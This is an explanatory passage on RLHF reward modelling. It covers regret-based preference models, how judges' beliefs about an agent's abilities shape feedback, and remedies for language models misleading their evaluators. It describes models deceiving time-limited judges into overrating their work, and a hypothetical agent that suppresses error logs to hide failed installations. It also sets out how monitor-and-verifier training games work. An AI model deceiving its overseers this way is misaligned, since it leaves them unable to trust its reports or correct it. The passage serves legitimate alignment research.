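Knox and colleagues tested the regret model on a delivery game in which a van had to reach its destination without hitting a sheep. Participants first learned the game's rewards as amounts of money and then compared short clips. After removing people who had misunderstood the task, the researchers had 1,812 choices from 50 people. On choices not used to fit the models, the regret model had an error of 0.57, compared with 0.62 for the usual model and 0.69 for guessing. This means that the typical probability given to people's actual choices was 57% for the regret model, 54%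 for the usual model and 50% for guessing, so both models leave most of the variation unexplained.

A separate analysis tested whether people considered the van's prospects as well as the rewards in the clip. It used pairs of clips whose total rewards differed by exactly 1, and then pairs that differed by exactly 2. In both groups, people tended to prefer the clip that improved the van's prospects more, with a correlation of at least 0.3.

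The choice of model affected the learned policies mainly when data were scarce. With about 18 to 90 answers, the regret model led to a near-optimal policy more often than the usual model. With about 180 or more, both models always did, though the regret model's policies were usually slightly better. The comparison favored the usual model, because Knox and colleagues had collected some of the data to improve its performance. Without those data, its policies did worse than acting at random.

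The usual model also has a theoretical weakness when all clips have the same length. Adding 2 to the reward for every step raises every clip's total by the same amount, so the model predicts the same choices. But if each step originally had a reward of -1, it now has a reward of 1, and the agent does best by never reaching the goal. The regret model can predict different choices after the change because different actions become optimal.

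People can judge regret only if they recognise good decisions. The best route in the delivery game was hard to find, but the regret model still predicted choices better. Because nothing in the game was random, the study can't show whether people forgive a sensible decision that turns out badly.

### What people think the agent can do

The regret model assumes that the agent will act optimally after the clip ends, which can be dangerous. Suppose a cliff road is worth 10 to a car that stays on it and −100 to one that falls off, while a longer inland road is worth 5. The cliff road is better only if the chance of falling is below 5/110, or about 4.5%. A person who trusts the car completely will prefer a clip of it taking the cliff road, even if the trained car drives badly.

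*A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) replaces the optimal policy in the regret model with the policy the human judge expects the agent to follow. In this theory, the ideal belief for a judge to hold is the one that leads them to give answers that train the best policy. If the agent has limited abilities, this need not be the belief that it will act optimally.

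They also limit the damage from a mistaken belief. If the person misjudges the value of one action in one state by δ, the trained policy loses at most

δ / (1 − γ)

of expected return. With γ = 0.9, a mistake of 1 costs at most 10. The proof assumes that each clip contains a single step, that the person answers without random errors, and that the policy obeys every answer.

When the person makes several mistakes, Dandekar and colleagues use the same formula with the largest δ. That seems too optimistic if the person overrates one action by 1 and underrates another in the same state by 1, because together these mistakes can hide a true difference of almost 2.

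They tested the effect on policies with simulated answers. An agent had to cross a 7×7 grid to a goal worth 200 while avoiding two cliff cells worth −200. It acted at random in a fixed share of steps, and the simulated person assumed a share that could be wrong. These are the average returns after training:

| Share of random steps the person assumed | Actual share 0% | Actual share 10% | Actual share 30% | Actual share 50% |
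|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7.9 | 3.1 | −4.1 | −8.5 |
| 10% | 3.5 | 1.5 | −4.9 | −10.9 |
| 30% | 1.7 | −0.9 | −3.7 | −8.2 |
| 50% | 3.5 | −0.3 | −4.1 | −7.4 |

The correct belief gave the best result in three of the four columns, though its lead at 30% was small. Underrating a perfect agent lowered the return more here than trusting a clumsy one too much, although Dandekar and colleagues emphasise the second danger. Assuming 50% random steps when there were none lowered the return by about 4.5, while the reverse mistake lowered it by about 1.1.

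Their human study used a driving simulator. One group first watched a video of the car driving safely, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third saw no video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of lawful drives, each with a faster drive and a more cautious one. Of 259 participants, 146 passed the quality checks, and the analysis used 46 from each group.

People who had seen the crash preferred the cautious drives more strongly than people who had seen the safe video did (p = 0.015), but the effect was small. If one person is drawn at random from each group, the chance that the one who saw the crash has the stronger preference for caution is 31 percentage points higher than the chance that the other does. Neither group differed significantly from the people who saw no video.

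The analysis included only answers that participants gave with extreme confidence, so the effect on ordinary answers could be different. A crash video might also make people care more about safety in general, without changing what they expect of this car. Participants rated the car's abilities lower in their written comments after the crash video, which supports the explanation that the video changed their beliefs about the car but doesn't rule out a general increase in concern for safety.

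### Language models and the people who check them

These problems arise more easily with language models, because much of an agent's work happens where the user doesn't look. Lang and Forré cite a 2024 experiment by Wen and colleagues in which people with limited time or expertise judged answers and programs. The models misled them into overrating the work, which is deceptive inflation with real judges.

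The strongest recent test of a remedy is Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*. The agent in their method earns a reward based on the outcome alone. A second language model, the monitor, reads the full record of the agent's actions and writes a critique. A third, the verifier, checks the critique. It gives the monitor a positive score for exposing real deception, zero for correctly finding none, and a negative score for anything else. The agent's payoff is

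reward for the outcome − λ · verifier's score

The monitor keeps learning along with the agent, so it can adapt when the agent finds new ways to deceive. Li and colleagues prove that the method tolerates some verifier errors. If the average score for any critique is off by less than half the score gap between a correct critique and a wrong one, the monitor still does best by being accurate. The agent then does best by being honest, provided the penalty outweighs any gain from deception.

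They trained models with 4 to 8 billion parameters on role-play, search and online shopping. Compared with the best alternative, the method did 26.0% better at reducing deception in role-play, 15.3% better at completing search tasks without deception, and 39.8% better at completing shopping tasks without deception. The gains persisted when the monitor was notably less capable than the agent.

This is promising evidence for AI-assisted judging, but the figures compare methods and don't show how often the trained agents still deceived. The monitor also had the full record, which a human judge or an outside auditor may not have.

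A penalty also corrects only one of the two failures. In the CUDA example with even odds, hidden failures occur in half the runs, so a penalty above 2 for each would make honest logging the better policy. But when the installation rarely works and the agent should stop, it has done nothing deceptive, so its penalty is zero. The suspicious person still undervalues its log, and RLHF still selects the attempt that will probably fail.

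### More information, better models or different questions

The most direct remedy is to show people more of the record, because this can correct both overestimates and underestimates. Full records take time to read, so Lang and colleagues suggest combining a few slow judgements of full records with many quick judgements of partial ones. They also suggest letting people question the agent about what it did, but this requires a way to get accurate answers from it. Disagreement summaries can direct people to the moments where two agents differ, but this helps only if the difference is visible in the clip.

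Dandekar and colleagues recommend telling people about the agent's known limitations, or regularly showing them how the current policy behaves. The choice of clips matters, because a single video shifted people's answers in their study. Clips of only the agent's best or worst driving would mislead people, so the sample needs to be representative.

Modelling human judges' limits is easier if the designer already knows what the judges believe. Li and colleagues object that hand-written models of beliefs don't carry over to open-ended language tasks, and the successful tests so far have used examples with only a handful of states. Modelling is more promising when the blind spot is known and narrow, such as when a camera can't show whether a hand has closed around a ball.

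Designers can also change when they ask people for feedback. *RLHS* (2025) distinguishes partial observation from misprediction, in which a person misjudges how an interaction with an AI system will affect them later. Asking after the consequences are known could help with both. Someone who tries to use NumPy the next day will find out whether the agent installed it. But waiting wouldn't expose the hidden CUDA failure, because CUDA is missing whether the agent tried to install it and failed or never tried.

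For that case, the designer can ask about a run described in full, including the suppressed error messages. Lang and Forré's theory allows for such questions, since the observations can be simulations made to probe people's opinions. Comparing a successful installation that suppressed error messages with one that logged them would show that both are worth 11, and rule out the values of 1 and 21. The algorithm can then apply the learned reward to real runs if it has access to the full record. Designers can only describe the kinds of concealment they have thought of, so a person or a monitor would still need to read some of the full records.
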